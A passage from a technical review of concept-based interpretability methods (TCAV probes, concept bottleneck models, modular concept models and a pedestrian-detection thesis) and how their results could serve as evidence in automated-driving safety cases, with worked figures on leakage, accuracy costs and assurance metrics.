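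Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, turn attacks into a test of rules, such as "what is not octagonal is not a stop sign". They attach probes for the concepts to the unchanged network and search for the smallest change to an image that breaks the rule. If o is the probe's value for "octagonal" and s the network's value for "stop sign", one way to express how well the rule holds is

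1 − (1 − o) · s.

With o = 0.8 and s = 0.95, this gives 0.81. If an attack lowers o to 0.1 and leaves s unchanged, the value drops to about 0.15. The network still classifies the image as a stop sign, so an ordinary test would record a correct answer. Retraining on such images made networks about as robust as conventional adversarial training did, and removed biases better. For a safety case, each rule violation needs checking, because the attack may have changed the probe's output without affecting the part of the network that recognises the sign.

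### Tests against a known answer

To test whether an attribution method is faithful, researchers need to already know what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture. In one training set the word always matched the class, and in the others a random word replaced it at different rates. They then tested each network on pictures without words to see whether it had relied on the word. All four had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some had relied on the word for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "word" closely followed these results.

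Fifty people then judged the same question from saliency maps of two of the networks. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Kim and colleagues also cite work in which saliency maps from networks with random weights resembled those from trained networks. So a map can outline a sign neatly without reflecting anything the network has learned.

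No one knows in advance which concepts a real perception network uses, so Dreyer and colleagues tested this with interventions. They switched off channels one by one, in order of importance according to each method, and measured how fast the output fell. On a network that labels street scenes, the best relevance rule scored 4.90 and ranking channels by their strongest activation scored 3.03, which confirms that a concept's presence is a poor guide to its use. They also calculated how much of each concept's relevance lay outside the object and compared this with the effect of replacing the background with noise or plain colour. The correlation was 0.80 for the detector YOLOv5 but only 0.55 for the street-scene network.

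### Why scores go wrong

Many errors start with the concept vector. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025, *Probing the Probes*) fitted ordinary probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected images without the concept that each probe misclassified as containing it. They then fitted a second probe for each concept, using these mistakes as positive examples. Although trained without any images of the concept, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. If a network depended only on the second vector's direction, which might represent fences and meadows, its sensitivity to the "horse" vector would still be 62% as large. TCAV's random-image test does not detect this, because the correlation is real and appears in every refit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes represent a concept better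 when they account for its location in the image.

*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the vector can also depend strongly on the choice of images without the concept, which is rather arbitrary. Repeating the fit can change the vector too, as in the 48-degree difference between runs in one layer of YOLOv5. Rotating the example vector (0.6, 0.8) by that angle changes the sensitivity from 0.08 to −0.27 in one direction and to 0.38 in the other.

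The result also depends on which layer is tested. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while some other concepts had more influence near the output. Reporting only the most reassuring result from ten layers is as misleading as reporting only the best of a dozen probes.

### What a clean result leaves open

Even a perfect concept vector can miss a dangerous dependence. Suppose a detector's output is the larger of two numbers, its response to the sign and its response to the cones:

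| Image | Sign response | Cone response | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign with cones | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Clear sign, cones removed | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sign in glare with cones | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sign in glare, no cones | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

On clear images, neither changing the cone response slightly nor removing the cones completely affects the detector's output, which suggests that the detector does not use cones. In glare, however, it depends on them entirely and misses a sign with no cones near it. Engineers would discover this only if they thought to repeat the test in glare.

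If the detector misses a sign after the cones are edited out of an image, and the edited image is realistic, that one miss refutes the claim that it always finds signs without cones. Engineers should still repeat the test with real cones on a closed road, in case the editing caused the miss. If the detector instead finds every sign in 300 representative images with the cones removed, engineers can claim only that, with 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1% of such signs under the same conditions. A TCAV score supports less, because it measures the effect of tiny changes and can't be converted into a failure rate.

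Clean results, however many, cannot prove that a detector relies on no wrong feature, because that claim covers every concept, including those nobody has named. They can still count as evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, which calls for confidence in the absence of unintended properties, not proof. Their weight depends on how thoroughly the engineers searched. A maker should therefore choose the concepts, layers, comparison images and driving conditions before the analysis and report every score, including those that failed the significance test.

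## Concept bottleneck models and the traffic-sign safety case

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is meant to avoid relying on features that nobody thought to test, because its output depends only on concepts its developers chose in advance. If this works as intended, a roadwork classifier with no concept for traffic cones cannot use cones.

### From image to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two functions:

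ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

The concept predictor g turns an image x into one value per concept, for example the probability that a sign is triangular. The label predictor f turns these values into the output, such as "roadwork". Developers can convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a training term that penalises each unit for differing from its concept's labelled value. Because f receives only the concept values, an engineer can read every number it uses. Some papers call the list of values ĉ a "concept vector", but it is different from the directions in activation space that TCAV uses.

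Reading concepts from such a layer is more accurate than searching for them in an ordinary network after training. When Koh and colleagues trained networks to identify 200 bird species, the bottleneck units misidentified 3.4% of the birds' attributes, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary network.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods on bird images, using 112 attributes as concepts, and on knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The x-ray figures below are root mean square errors.

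| Method | How g and f learn | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | g learns from images and true concepts, f from true concepts and labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | g learns as above, then f learns from the values that g predicts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | g and f learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises the sum

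Σ [ label error + λ × concept error ]

over the training images, where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The bottleneck cost no accuracy on the x-rays, but on the birds it cost between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points.

A person who notices a wrong concept value can correct it and recompute the output with f. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results because its f had been trained on true values. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error.

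Correcting concepts by hand is impractical in a car at 120 km/h, but developers can use the same operation as a test. For example, they can change "construction symbol" from 1 to 0 and check that the output is no longer "roadwork". In a bottleneck model, they know which number to change, whereas in an ordinary network they would first have to find the direction in the activations that represents the concept.

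A bottleneck may also reduce reliance on an object's surroundings. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Their explanation is that many species share an attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds. For road signs, this reasoning applies to "triangular", which many warning signs share, but not to "construction symbol", which belongs to a single sign that usually stands near cones. The concept predictor g could still learn to use cones as a clue to the symbol, even though the label predictor f has no cone concept.

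### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information beyond the concept's meaning. Suppose g gives "red border" a value of 0.97 on warning signs and 0.88 on speed limits. Both values mean that the border is red, but f can learn that 0.88 indicates a speed limit. An engineer who reads "red border: 0.88" would not know that f also uses this number to identify the sign.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by giving the x-ray model only one concept at a time. A predictor that received the true value of that concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottleneck had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. The value labelled as a single medical finding therefore carried most of the network's information about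 the knee.

Separate training does not prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct concept labels were no help and a guess would be right half the time. Yet f reached 69% accuracy, even though g had been trained without the odd-or-even labels. The probability that g outputs depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

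Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ its predicted value, y the label and H(y) the number of bits needed to identify the label. For example, take four equally common signs, two of them triangular, so that H(y) is 2 bits. The true value of "triangular" halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit. If g gives the four signs the values 0.98, 0.91, 0.06 and 0.01, its output identifies the sign completely, which is 2 bits. The leakage is then (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

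Ordinary test scores can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model's label accuracy did not change, but the second's fell to about a third. Such a drop proves leakage, but a model can still have leakage without one.

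### Rounding concepts to 0 or 1

The usual remedy is to round each value before passing it to f, which gives a "hard" concept. In the four-sign example, the rounded values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so "triangular" reveals exactly 1 bit and the leakage is zero. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the labels. The model with soft values still scored well, and rounding reduced its accuracy to around 50%, the accuracy expected from uninformative concepts.

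Rounding does not remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about the data than expected. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also reports leakage with yes-or-no concepts, though it is weaker.

Rounding also removes legitimate information. If shade falls on a roadwork sign, g might give "construction symbol" a value of 0.49. An f that receives this soft value could weigh it against the other concepts and still choose "roadwork", but rounding turns it into 0. The 2022 study limits this loss by repeating the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each time and averaging the results.

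The loss is larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then necessary. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck classified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, provided its training also penalised wrong labels after all named concepts had been corrected. For a given species, this model's five most heavily weighted inputs included on average 4.3 of the five weighted most heavily in the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random initialisation.

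The unnamed values are a problem for a safety case because a maker would cite a bottleneck to argue that the output does not depend on cones, and any of the 500 values might encode cones. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage encouraging such shortcuts is a legitimate concern, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not address the question further. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the concept list is complete by training a classifier on the true concepts. If even a flexible classifier does badly, the list is incomplete, and they would not use a concept-based model for the task without more labelled concepts.

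Developers can also test for leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares two classifiers that use only the concepts least related to the label, one with true values and one with predicted values. If the classifier with predicted values does better, those values are leaking information about the label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. A model whose concepts came from a general image-and-text network, without human labels, failed this test badly.

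A leakage score near zero does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored 0.0017 for concepts-task leakage while the others scored 0.05 to 0.11. That design scored low because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### A safety case for roadwork signs

Traffic signs suit a concept bottleneck model well, because regulations define each sign by its colours, shape and symbols. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (2024), Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues use one in a system that hands control back to the driver at motorway roadworks. To their knowledge, this is the first use of concept-based models in a safety argument. The component they examine classifies pictures that already show a sign, so the argument does not cover finding the sign in the road scene.

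They used data from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which covers 43 classes of sign. They described these classes with 43 concepts (the matching number is a coincidence) in five groups, and proposed a rule for each group that a monitor could check while the vehicle drives.

| Group | Concepts | Rule | Roadwork sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main colour | Blue, red, white, yellow | Exactly one | White |
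| Border colour | Red, white | At most one | Red |
| Shape | Round, square, triangle, octagon | Exactly one | Triangle |
| Number | Digits | At most three | None |
| Symbol | Construction site, ice, arrows and others | At most three | Construction site |

Each class has its own combination of concepts, so one table with 43 rows is enough to label the whole dataset. The concept predictor g is a standard image network that the researchers adapted to output 43 values. They used sequential training with hard concepts, which means they trained g first, rounded its outputs at 0.5, and then trained f, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, on the rounded values.

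Costa de Araujo and colleagues attach the results to the goals in Burton and Herd's argument structure:

| Goal | What the bottleneck is meant to add |
|---|---|
| G2, specification | A description of each sign in concepts that people understand |
| G4, design | A layer that engineers can read, and rules on its values that limit the effect of remaining errors |
| G5, performance | Additional requirements on individual concepts |
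| G6, operation | Rules that flag implausible combinations on the road |

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers trained the bottleneck 50 times from different random starts and compared it with an ordinary network of the same design as g. They averaged precision (the share of a network's predictions of a class that are correct) and recall over the 43 classes.

| | Bottleneck, average | Ordinary network, average | Bottleneck, best | Ordinary network, best |
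|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

On the 12,630 test images, the average accuracies correspond to about 336 errors for the bottleneck model, almost three times the 119 for the ordinary network. The bottleneck model's average recall on roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower, or roughly ten more missed signs among the 480 in the test set.

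The best bottleneck missed only one roadwork sign, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that careful tuning could reduce the gap to about that level. But they measured every run on the same test images, so a manufacturer would need new images to confirm the result of the best of 50 runs. Even if that run had not been selected as the best, one miss in 480 would show only that the network misses fewer than about 1% of such signs, with 95% confidence.

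They attribute the loss mainly to hard concepts and to a design they had not fully refined. This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a version with soft values, which would have measured how much of the loss comes from rounding.

### Requirements for individual concepts

The component's safety requirement is to detect roadwork signs. For an ordinary network, the researchers refine this into minimum values for recall and precision. The bottleneck allows four more requirements, which set a minimum recall on roadwork signs for each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site". If the network misses too many signs, engineers can tell which concept is responsible. As in Schwalbe and Schels's proposal to split a network, engineers can trace each requirement to a particular output.

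The researchers leave the minimum values open and do not report the four recalls. A maker would have to set the values carefully, because concept errors add up. If g misses each of the four concepts in 1% of images, it may miss at least one in up to 4% of images.

Recall alone is also a weak test of a concept. Every roadwork sign is white, so a g that predicted "white" for every image would have perfect recall for "white" on roadwork signs. The maker would also need to test each concept on signs that lack it.

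### The 342 images with a concept error

Costa de Araujo and colleagues counted how often the concepts and the label were right for one bottleneck, treating the concepts as correct only if all 43 were.

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The network made a concept error on 342 images but still got the label right on 57 of them, or one in six. In one example, g predicted a red border on the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, which has none, perhaps because the background was dark. A test that checks only labels counts all 57 as successes. Costa de Araujo and colleagues find such cases particularly worrying because an explanation based on the concepts would be wrong even though the output is right.

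The 57 images have two possible explanations, with different consequences for safety. The label predictor f may tolerate small errors by choosing the sign that fits best, which would be useful redundancy. But f learned from the concepts that g predicted, so it may have learned g's habitual mistakes. If g often reports a red border on this sign, f could come to treat "red border" together with "diagonal stripes" as a mark of it, and the value for "red border" would then carry information unrelated to borders. The counts do not distinguish between these explanations. Training f independently, on the 43 true concept combinations, would rule out the second.

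The zero rests on 12,288 images, but these give f at most 43 different inputs, because f receives the same input for every image of a class when all concepts are right. The zero shows that f maps correct concepts to correct labels, which an engineer could also confirm by checking a table with 43 rows. It provides no evidence about whether g recognises the concepts.

Still, f has the advantage of being small enough to test completely. The five rules allow somewhat more than ten million combinations of concepts, and a computer could run f on every one. A complete test is impossible for g because its input is an image with about 150,000 colour values. Testing f this way would also expose a gap in the design, since f has to output one of the 43 signs even for a combination that fits none of them.

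### A roadwork sign read as "yield"

The best bottleneck missed one roadwork sign. For that sign, g detected white, the red border and the triangle but not the construction symbol. Those three concepts together define a yield sign, which is what f predicted. In the car, this error would leave the driver without a transition demand.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues use this case to show that engineers can trace an error to a single concept. With an ordinary network, they would only know that it had confused two signs. But the combination of concepts breaks none of the five rules, because it has one main colour, one border colour and one shape, and the rules allow a sign without a symbol. A stricter rule that accepts only the 43 known combinations would not catch the error either, because the combination for a yield sign is one of them.

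The case also supports a conclusion the researchers do not draw, that their list of concepts is an insufficient specification. A yield sign is a triangle pointing down and a roadwork sign is a triangle pointing up, but the vocabulary has only one "triangle" concept. With a separate concept for an inverted triangle, g might have reported an upright triangle with a red border and no symbol. No sign in the dataset looks like this, so a rule could have flagged it.

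The omission is easy to overlook because the 43 combinations are all different without it, which is enough to tell signs apart as long as g makes no mistakes. To detect a single mistake, two signs must differ in at least two concepts. If they differ in only one, an error in that concept turns one valid combination into the other, and no rule on the concepts can detect it. Error-detecting codes work the same way, and a maker could apply this principle to every pair of signs whose confusion would be dangerous. For instance, the signs for 20 km/h and 120 km/h differ only in the digit 1, and a concept for the number of digits would separate them further.

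### Hamming distance as a measure of severity

To measure how wrong a prediction is, Costa de Araujo and colleagues count the concepts that differ from the true ones:

h = Σᵢ (cᵢ XOR ĉᵢ),

where XOR gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. This count is known as the Hamming distance. They present four errors in detail, and the last column applies their rules to each.

| True sign | Label | Concept errors | Distance | Rules broken |
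|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | Misses the symbol | 1 | None |
| End of 80 km/h limit | Correct | Adds a red border | 1 | None |
| Ice or snow | Keep right | Misses all four concepts and adds three | 7 | None |
| Priority road | No entry | Misses all three concepts | 3 | Main colour, shape |

The distance is useful for finding bad images. A large value would quickly alert an engineer to the badly degraded picture of the ice sign, for example. It is much less useful as a measure of danger, which is how the researchers present it. A missed roadwork sign and a harmless error in a correct answer both have a distance of 1, as would reading 20 km/h as 120 km/h. Severity depends on what the car does with the wrong label, so assessing it requires an analysis of driving scenarios.

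The rules catch only one of the three wrong labels. The worst prediction, with a distance of 7, passes because g replaced one complete sign with another. Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not report how many of the 285 wrong labels the rules would flag, and goal G6 depends on that number.

### Concepts that always occur together

An argument based on concepts assumes that g recognises each concept by its own appearance. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, examined this assumption on the same dataset, also with 43 concepts. Some of these concepts are strongly correlated because traffic law puts them on the same signs. Only the stop sign is octagonal or has the word "stop", so a network that recognises one of these features can predict the other without learning it. "White" and "red border" also appear together on many signs.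 A network could therefore meet some of the four requirements for the roadwork sign by recognising one feature that warning signs share.

To test whether a network separates two concepts, engineers need images that show one without the other. Heidemann and colleagues found enough such images for only 18 of the 903 possible concept pairs. They also edited signs to remove either the digit 1 or the digit 2, which are strongly correlated in the dataset. Removing the 1 barely changed the network's prediction for "1", while removing the 2 changed its predictions for both digits.

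They then generated images of simple solids so that they could control the correlation between objects. When a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together in training, the network recognized the ring with 99.5% accuracy on test images without the correlation, but the ball with only 43.1%. When the correlation was 0.89 and the network was trained on half of the images, a test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem, but removing the object from the image did.

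Giving more weight in training to images that contain only one of the two objects raised the accuracy for the faceted ball from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. This method requires some images in which one concept appears without the other. A manufacturer would have to render or edit images of an octagon without the word "stop".

Labelling signs by class adds to the difficulty, because every roadwork sign gets the label "red border" even where glare or dirt hides the border. Training therefore rewards g for inferring the border from other features. Because g might then report a red border that the camera cannot see, its concept values are poor evidence of what was visible. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues used notes on which parts were visible and corrected only the attributes of those parts. A maker could add similar labels for signs,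 but would have to annotate every image.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts as a threat to their results, because correlation makes it hard to tell whether the network has learned each concept. They also concede that the concept predictor, g, remains a black box. The bottleneck makes the step from concepts to label readable, but all 285 wrong labels came with a concept error, so most of what needs explaining happens inside g. Evidence about g would have to come from the methods engineers use on any other network, such as removing a concept from the image or testing under glare. Costa de Araujo and colleagues mention concept whitening, which aligns a layer's activations with separately learned concepts, as a possible improvement. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that after whitening they could still predict each concept from the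 values meant for the others.

The main threat to wider use, according to the researchers, is that traffic signs are a simple case. Pedestrians are harder to describe in concepts, just as they are harder to define in a specification. The researchers think systematic methods of defining and labelling concepts are needed before concept bottleneck models can be useful for such tasks.

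## Concept-structured models for pedestrians and whole driving scenes

No regulation defines what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers will probably have to revise their first list of pedestrian concepts, and they must retrain and retest the network after each revision. A concept model for harder tasks therefore needs to be easy to revise as well as accurate.

### One network per concept

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a separate network, or module, to detect each concept, such as a red border on a sign. The modules share no weights, and a short final step combines their outputs into a class.

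The proposal suits the development cycle that ISO/PAS 8800 expects. Developers collect data, design and train a model, test it against the safety requirements, look for the causes of its failures, and repeat until the evidence is sufficient. If all concepts share one network, fixing one may make another worse. With modules, developers can retrain the "red border" module and leave the others unchanged. Earlier tests of the other modules stay valid, so developers need to retest only the retrained module and the combined classifier.

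Heidemann and colleagues worked through one such cycle on the German traffic signs. Their initial list of 43 concepts had the same weakness as the list in the roadwork safety case, because a yield sign differed from most warning signs only in lacking a symbol. They replaced "triangular" with separate concepts for triangles that point up and triangles that point down, so that these signs differed in three concepts instead of one. Before training any module, they tested the change by randomly flipping up to 5% of the correct concept values and classifying signs from the corrupted values. Accuracy fell faster for yield signs than for other signs with the single triangle concept, but the drop for yield signs was much smaller with two.

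For the final step, a simple rule that picks the class whose row in the concept table is closest to the modules' outputs did better than a decision tree and a random forest, with 97.66% accuracy when the modules passed on confidence values between 0 and 1. Rounding those values to 0 or 1 lowered its accuracy to 96.01%. Unlike a trained label predictor, the rule cannot learn to exploit leakage in the confidence values.

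They then retrained four weak modules with extra images from African, Arabic and Belgian sign collections. An ordinary classifier could not easily use these images because the collections contain different classes of sign, but a module for "curve to the left" needs only images with that symbol. The four modules improved by about 2 to 5 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, or about 21 more correct classifications among the 12,630 test images.

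The study includes no ordinary classifier for comparison, so it does not measure how much modularity reduces performance. The ordinary network in the roadwork safety case averaged 99.06% on the same benchmark, though in a different set-up. A car would also have to run 44 networks for every sign. The method relies on a table that links concepts to classes, which engineers can write for traffic signs but not for pedestrians.

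### Body parts as concepts

Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (University of Oldenburg, defended December 2025), uses the head, torso, arm and leg as concepts. Shared layers turn the camera image into a grid of activation vectors, which two parallel branches take as input. The detection branch predicts the centre of each pedestrian and the size of the surrounding box. The concept branch predicts which body part, if any, each grid position shows.

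The concept branch compares the activation vector z at a position with a learned vector c for each body part. For "head", it calculates the squared distance

d = Σₖ (zₖ − cₖ)²

and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(μ − d)/s + η])),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of such distances, and training sets β and η. With a positive β, p exceeds one half when d is smaller than μ + ηs/β, which Feifel calls the critical distance. Unlike a TCAV concept vector, which is a direction, c is a point, and the network reports a head wherever the activations are close enough to it.

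Closeness has this meaning only because training enforces it. Besides the usual terms for boxes and body parts, the loss contains a clustering term, which is the average squared distance between positions that show a part and the vector for that part. A separation term pushes all other positions away:

separation = λ/N · Σ [ψ(d) · (δ′ − d)]².

N is the number of these other positions, λ is a weight, and δ′ is three times the critical distance. The factor ψ is 1 at the critical distance and falls exponentially to 0.0001 at δ′. If the critical distance is 0.5, a background position contributes about 57 to the sum at a distance of 0.3, 1 at 0.5 and 0.000025 at 1.0. Training therefore concentrates on background that the network would mistake for a head.

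An earlier design in the thesis uses prototypes instead of named parts. The network learns four prototype vectors for "pedestrian centre" without labels for what each should represent, and detects a pedestrian where the activations are similar enough to them. Feifel looked at the five pedestrians closest to each prototype and found it hard to tell what distinguished the four prototypes. The distances in his plots range only from about 2.42 to 2.44, so the rescaling step has to magnify a very small difference between pedestrians and background.

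The concept-based detector is easier to interpret, but it is not a concept bottleneck, because the detection branch produces the boxes before body parts are considered. A rule then deletes any box without a detected body part. This rule can remove a false pedestrian but cannot add one that the detection branch missed.

### Results on visible pedestrians

Feifel evaluates the detectors only on "clearly visible" pedestrians, in one group up to 24 m away and another from 24 m to 48 m. These limits are roughly the stopping distances from 30 and 50 km/h on a road with little grip. The miss rate is the share of these pedestrians without a matching box, averaged on a logarithmic scale over nine confidence settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false box per image. The table compares each design with a baseline that has the same shared layers, either MDLA or HRNet. The concept-based detector's baseline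 also predicts body parts but has no concept vectors.

| Design and test images | Up to 24 m, baseline | Up to 24 m, new design | 24–48 m, baseline | 24–48 m, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, MDLA, real images | 2.18% | 0.92% | 5.07% | 6.89% |
| Concepts, MDLA, synthetic images | 3.76% | 3.45% | 3.29% | 3.18% |
| Concepts, HRNet, synthetic images | 4.69% | 4.68% | 3.22% | 3.24% |

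The prototype detector misses about five fewer of the 416 nearby pedestrians in the real images, but about twelve more of the 662 farther away. The prototype results in the table come from real images and the concept results from synthetic ones, so the table does not show which design is better.

Feifel concludes that the concept-based detector outperforms its baseline, but the HRNet results show no difference, and the small advantage with MDLA depends on how he counts false boxes. If each network is allowed one false box per image, the baseline misses 1.73% of nearby pedestrians and the concept-based detector 1.92%. If each is allowed one "ghost", a box nowhere near a pedestrian, per ten images, the baseline misses 2.26% and the concept-based detector 2.06%. Each difference is about four of the 2,083 pedestrians. Feifel also used the same images to choose the best version from each training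 run.

The results do support his more modest conclusion that making a network interpretable does not have to reduce its performance. In the roadwork safety case, a bottleneck nearly tripled the errors. Here the detection branch can still use all the activations, so adding the concepts reduces accuracy only slightly, but for the same reason they explain little about why the network detects a pedestrian.

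### From synthetic to real images

A simulator outlines body parts automatically, so Feifel trained a network on labelled synthetic images and then adapted it to unlabelled real street scenes. A frozen copy of the trained network marks pedestrians and body parts in the real images. A second copy learns from the frozen copy's predictions with a box confidence above 0.6, while still learning from the synthetic labels. Boxes with a confidence between 0.1 and 0.6 do not affect training. The final network uses a running average of the second copy's weights.

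The table gives results on real images. The last column is the overlap between predicted and true body parts (IoU) for nearby pedestrians.

| Network | Labelled training images | Missed, up to 24 m | Missed, 24–48 m | Body-part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Synthetic | 19.79% | 25.82% | 47.9% |
| Concept-based | Synthetic | 17.44% | 25.70% | 60.1% |
| Concept-based, adapted | Synthetic | 8.26% | 14.78% | 66.7% |
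| Baseline | Real | 3.03% | 5.70% | 74.9% |

Concept vectors improved recognition of body parts in real images by 12 percentage points but reduced missed pedestrians much less. This fits the architecture, in which only the concept branch uses the vectors. Adaptation then halved misses among nearby pedestrians, but Feifel reports no baseline adapted in the same way, so the gain may come from the self-training rather than the concepts. The adapted network still misses nearly three times as many nearby pedestrians as a baseline trained on labelled real images. The process also needed some labelled real images, which Feifel used to monitor training.

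### What assurance metrics measure

Feifel separates these detection metrics from "assurance metrics", which measure properties of the network that he expects to reduce functional insufficiencies. One is the body-part overlap in the table above. The other is cluster quality, which for each body part is

CQ = (b − a) / max(a, b).

For "head", 99% of head positions lie within distance a of the head vector, and 99% of background positions lie farther than distance b from it. If a is 0.1 and b is 1.0, the quality is 0.9. If the two groups overlap, the quality is negative. On synthetic images, the average quality over the four parts is 0.91 for the concept-based detector and −0.19 for the baseline.

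The large gap partly reflects the choice of measure. The baseline has no concept vectors, so Feifel calculated a centre for each body part afterwards by averaging activations, but the baseline's training never rewarded closeness to these centres. With MDLA layers, its body-part overlap is 90.0%, against 91.0% for the concept-based detector, so it separates the parts almost as well by other means. Standard clustering measures also show smaller gains. The silhouette coefficient, where 1 is perfect, rises only from 0.10 to 0.29, which Feifel attributes to the coefficient's poor handling of scattered background. The Davies–Bouldin index, where lower is better, barely changes, from 1.61 to 1.60.

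One of the reported values is also inconsistent with the definition. Replacing the 99% limits with medians can only lower a and raise b, so the quality cannot fall. But for the concept-based detector, Feifel reports 0.91 with the 99% limits and 0.85 with medians. An assessor would have to ask for the calculation before accepting either number.

A statistical test in the thesis shows that correctly recognised body parts are significantly closer to their concept vectors than background is. This adds little, because the result largely follows from how the network makes its decision: it recognises a part only when the part lies within the critical distance.

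### Whether structure "inherently provides evidence"

Feifel states that a structured activation space "inherently provides evidence" that a detector works correctly. One branch of his GSN diagram covers the risk of missing clearly visible pedestrians and is supported by detection metrics. Another covers functional insufficiencies and is supported by the network's interpretability and assurance metrics. In Burton and Herd's structure, this second branch belongs mainly to the design goal, which is that the type of network suits the task and its training reduces known weaknesses.

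The evidence has some value for that goal. Feifel borrows the idea of traceability from DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft. He writes requirements, for example that the activation space must have an explicit structure, traces them to particular loss terms, and measures the result. A maker could repeat the measurement after every retraining and investigate any drop in quality. An ordinary network has no such stated requirements to check against.

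The performance goal needs evidence that detectors with better clusters miss fewer pedestrians, and Feifel's results suggest that the link is weak. When the concept-based detector, trained on synthetic images, is tested on real images instead of synthetic ones, its cluster quality drops only from 0.91 to 0.82, but its miss rate for nearby pedestrians rises from 3.45% to 17.44%. A maker that relied on cluster quality to check whether the detector worked on real roads would have had little warning. A better test would compare distances for missed and detected pedestrians to see whether they predict misses.

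### Pedestrians whose parts are hidden

The figures for the new detectors leave out many of the most dangerous cases. Of the 1,804 pedestrians within 48 m in Feifel's real test images, 726 (40%) are not "clearly visible" because objects or other people hide too much of them. For pedestrians with less than about 65% of the body in view, he gives results only for a baseline without body parts. That baseline misses between 42% and 48% of them, depending on its shared layers, compared with 9% to 11% of pedestrians who are mostly in view.

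Suppose a child stands behind a parked car with only the head showing. The concept branch may recognise the head, but the detection branch has to infer the centre of a body that the parked car hides. If it fails, the automated car receives no box for the child, even if the concept branch has found the head. Now suppose the detection branch succeeds, but the child's bulky hood puts the activations beyond the critical distance for "head". The rule then deletes a correct box because it contains no recognised part.

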